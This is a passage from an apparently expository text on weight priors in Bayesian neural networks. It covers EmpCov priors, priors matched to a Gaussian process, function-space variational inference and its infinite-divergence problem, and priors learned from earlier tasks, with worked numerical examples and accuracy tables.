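| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Too few draws cannot explain HMC's results, because its accuracy on brightened images was 22.3% with 100 draws and only 23.4% with 1,200. Sharma and colleagues found that the chains in the HMC study disagreed most on damaged images, which leaves some doubt about the exact figures for larger networks. That doubt does not affect the argument about unconstrained weights, which applies to the exact posterior.

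It also explains why cruder methods are more robust. The members of a deep ensemble are approximate MAP solutions. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from late in training, after weight decay has shrunk the unused combinations. When the data determine only the sum of two weights, mean-field inference gives each weight a narrow distribution. But it can represent the posterior over a single unused weight exactly, so it should share HMC's problem with pixels that are always black. The good results of ensembles and MultiSWAG on damaged images are therefore poor evidence that the exact average would do well on them.

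MAP's robustness comes only partly from the prior. SGD without weight decay was still competitive on damaged digits, because weights usually start close to zero and unused ones stay there. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues started SGD from larger weights, it became less robust to most kinds of damage.

Averaging can hurt even without a shift when there are very few training examples, because many combinations of inputs are then constant by chance. With 50 MNIST examples, HMC classified 53.4% of test images correctly and MAP 66.4%. With 1,000 examples they were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

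### A prior matched to the inputs

Cooling the whole posterior shrinks the unused weights. At T = 0.01 their variance falls by a factor of 100, so the noise in the example above falls from 1.58 to 0.16. In the experiments, this temperature improved performance on noisy images but worsened it on images with some other kinds of damage, and it helped little on average.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed changing the prior instead. For the weights into each first-layer unit, their EmpCov prior is

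p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance s², the weights have prior variance αs² + ε. Weights on pixels that are always black therefore have variance ε. With ε = 0.0001, the ten weights in the example add noise of only 0.016. For a convolutional network, Σ is the covariance of the image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

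With this prior, a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. One trained on CIFAR-10 became competitive with a deep ensemble, including on photographs from a different dataset, but it still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast. On MNIST, the prior hardly helped with changes in brightness or added fog.

Changes in brightness need a different prior. Adding a constant c to every pixel shifts a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights. In a 5 × 5 filter with independent weights of variance 1, that sum has a standard deviation of 5, so brightening by 0.5 shifts the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.5. A prior that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits but not on digits with Gaussian noise.

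The EmpCov prior can also reduce accuracy. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the class of every training image but not of the test images. These pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them. A fully connected network reached 87.0% accuracy with EmpCov, compared with 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian prior and 88.7% with MAP.

Each of these priors encodes a guess about how future inputs will differ from past ones. That is a legitimate use of a prior, and the default prior encodes a worse guess. Independent weights with a large variance imply a strong but unknown connection between the corner of an image and the digit in the middle, which hardly anyone believes. The expected-loss argument for averaging still stands, because it applies only to a prior that someone holds. The practical case for averaging is weaker, because a mistake like this doesn't affect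 the fit to the training data and may not show until the inputs change.

### How much does the choice of weight prior matter?

On ordinary test data, the shape of the prior over weights seems to matter little. Izmailov and colleagues compared three priors in the HMC study, using the film-review network and 80 draws for each. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails. They also varied the scale of the Gaussian, and every value they tried beat SGD. Cheng and colleagues also found little difference between four families of priors, using inference methods that need less computation.

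Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects P(f) more than the prior over weights does. One possible reason is that, by the central limit theorem, the sums in a wide layer are close to Gaussian for any weight distribution with finite variance. Changing the type of distribution while keeping its variance therefore changes P(f) very little.

But all the priors in these comparisons have mean zero and treat the weights as independent. The EmpCov prior makes weights correlated and changed accuracy on noisy digits by more than 25 percentage points. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried heavier-tailed independent priors on damaged digits, none matched MAP in every case. Correlations between weights can matter a great deal even if the shape of each weight's distribution does not.

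### Matching a Gaussian process

A more ambitious approach is to decide what the functions should look like and then find a prior over weights that produces them. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, took a Gaussian process as the target, because its kernel directly controls how smooth and how large the functions are. Their method repeats four steps:

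1. Choose a set of inputs, such as a few dozen training images.
2. Draw random functions from the Gaussian process and from the network's current prior, and record their values at those inputs.
3. Estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, which is the least average distance one would have to move the values of one to turn it into the other. A second, small network learns to make this estimate.
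4. Adjust the prior over weights to reduce the distance.

The simplest version of the method adjusts only two numbers per layer, the variance of the weights and the variance of the biases. A hierarchical version treats these variances as random, so the training data can influence them later. Once the prior is fixed, a stochastic-gradient sampler draws from the posterior.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. In the table, "fixed" priors are standard choices, and "matched" priors are adjusted towards the Gaussian process.

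| Prior or method | LeNet-5 | VGG16 | PreResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed | 74.65% | 81.47% | 85.34% |
| Gaussian, matched | 75.15% | 83.34% | 86.86% |
| Hierarchical, fixed | 75.22% | 86.03% | 87.26% |
| Hierarchical, matched | 76.51% | 87.03% | 88.20% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 71.13% | 81.96% | 87.77% |

Matching the prior to a Gaussian process improved accuracy in every case, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. On VGG16, adjusting the prior variances to fit the data, without a Gaussian process, brought a larger gain of 4.6 points. Switching from LeNet-5 to PreResNet-20 under the fixed Gaussian prior raised accuracy by 10.7 points, which supports the HMC study's conclusion that architecture matters most.

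The best matched prior also beat the ensemble on damaged images at every level of severity. This does not show that the exact posterior would be robust, because the sampler was a form of SGHMC, and in the HMC study such samplers were much more robust than HMC.

Wilson and Izmailov warned that a prior designed to mimic a familiar Gaussian process may lose what makes networks useful, including their ability to learn features. The results for convolutional networks do not support this concern. The target Gaussian process has a kernel that compares images pixel by pixel, and Wilson and Izmailov's own Gaussian process with such a kernel reached only 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The matched networks did far better, so they had evidently not become copies of the target.

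They could hardly have done so, because adjusting a few variances per layer leaves the convolutional structure alone, and comparing functions on 32 images at a time determines only coarse properties, such as how evenly a random network spreads images over the classes. Wenzel and colleagues had already shown that the fixed Gaussian prior does badly on that property. The warning would apply more strongly to a method that matched its target closely. Tran and colleagues call their choice of target "essentially heuristic" and cite no theory that favours it.

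### When the divergence is infinite

Other researchers keep the target prior over functions and change the inference method. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes the KL penalty of variational inference between distributions over functions instead of weights, so the prior stays the same however wide the network is. That would avoid the problem of wide mean-field networks whose predictions barely depend on the data.

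Sun and colleagues proved that the divergence between two distributions over functions is the largest value obtainable by comparing them at any finite set of inputs. Nobody can search every set, so they sampled sets that mixed training inputs with random points from the region where the network would have to predict. Searching for the set with the largest divergence worked badly because it tended to pick points near the training data, so nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. With sampled sets and a periodic prior, the network continued a periodic pattern sensibly beyond the data.

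The method has a basic flaw because the divergence is infinite for almost any network and any Gaussian process with infinitely many degrees of freedom, such as one with an RBF kernel. Sun and colleagues anticipated this problem, and Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved it in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*. In the one-weight model f(x) = bx, for example, the value at 2 is always exactly twice the value at 1, and such a Gaussian process gives that exact ratio a probability of zero. Similarly, the values of a network with k weights at more than k inputs lie on a surface to which the Gaussian process gives zero probability.

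An infinite penalty cannot be used to rank approximations. Sampling finite sets of points hides this problem because the penalty at a few points can be finite. But the penalty grows without limit as one adds points, so the result depends on how many the user chooses. Burt and colleagues tested the approach on linear regression, where the exact posterior is known, and found that every version based on finite sets overfitted to some extent.

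The theorem means only that this divergence is the wrong measure of how well networks approximate Gaussian processes; the approximation may still be good. The Wasserstein distance avoids the problem because it depends on how far apart the function values are, not on whether both distributions allow them. Researchers have found two other ways round it.

One option is to use the same architecture for the prior and the posterior. The divergence over functions is then never larger than the divergence over weights, which is finite for the usual choices. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) builds on this. The architectures must match because, as Burt and colleagues showed, the divergence can be infinite even between two one-layer ReLU networks of different widths. The drawback is that the user must again specify a prior over weights, which the method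 was meant to avoid.

The other is to change the divergence. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, effectively add a small constant γ to the variance of both distributions in every direction. Suppose that the prior has variance 1 in some direction and the approximation has variance v, with equal means. The ordinary divergence is

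½(v − 1 − ln v),

which is 1.8 for v = 0.01, 6.4 for v = 0.000001, and infinite for v = 0. With γ = 0.01, the regularised divergence is only 1.8 even when v = 0. Cinquin and Bamler report that networks trained this way take on the smoothness or periodicity of the chosen Gaussian process and give competitive estimates of uncertainty. The objective is no longer the one that Bayes' rule implies, however, and γ is one more number to choose.

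Even sound inference needs a good prior. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) combines Gaussian process priors with the Laplace approximation and works best on scientific data, where people can specify the smoothness or periodicity they expect. The method also improved results on images, but the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to find good priors over functions with such high-dimensional inputs.

### Learning the prior from other data

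If nobody can write down a good prior for images, it may be possible to learn one from other images. In 2022, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Wilson, trained a network on a large dataset and fitted a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passed through. They widened the Gaussian and used it as the prior for a new task with less data. Standard practice keeps only the trained weights as a starting point for further training, whereas the Gaussian also records which combinations of weights could vary with little effect on the fit to the first dataset. Averaging with this prior gave better predictions than ordinary fine-tuning or averaging with a default prior.

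Widening the prior matters because the new task may differ from the earlier one. Suppose the new task has one weight and one observation of it with noise variance 1. The table gives the expected squared error of the posterior mean when the estimate from the earlier task is 1.5.

| Prior | True weight 2 | True weight −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default: mean 0, variance 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Learned: mean 1.5, variance 0.25 | 0.20 | 7.88 |
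| Learned and widened: mean 1.5, variance 2.5 | 0.53 | 1.51 |

Widening the narrow prior gives up part of its large benefit when the tasks are alike, but makes the severe losses it causes when they differ much smaller.

Learning from several earlier tasks gives direct evidence of how much tasks vary. In 2018, Ron Amit and Ron Meir proposed a method that learns the prior this way, by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound across the tasks. A prior learned from separate data also meets the PAC-Bayes requirement that the prior not depend on the new training set.

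The benefit of a learned prior shrinks as data accumulate. With 100 observations and a true weight of 2, the default prior in the example gives an expected error of 0.0102 and the narrow learned prior gives 0.0096. But more data of the same kind never constrain some weights, such as those on the black corners of the digit images. A prior learned from more varied images could still make a difference for those weights.
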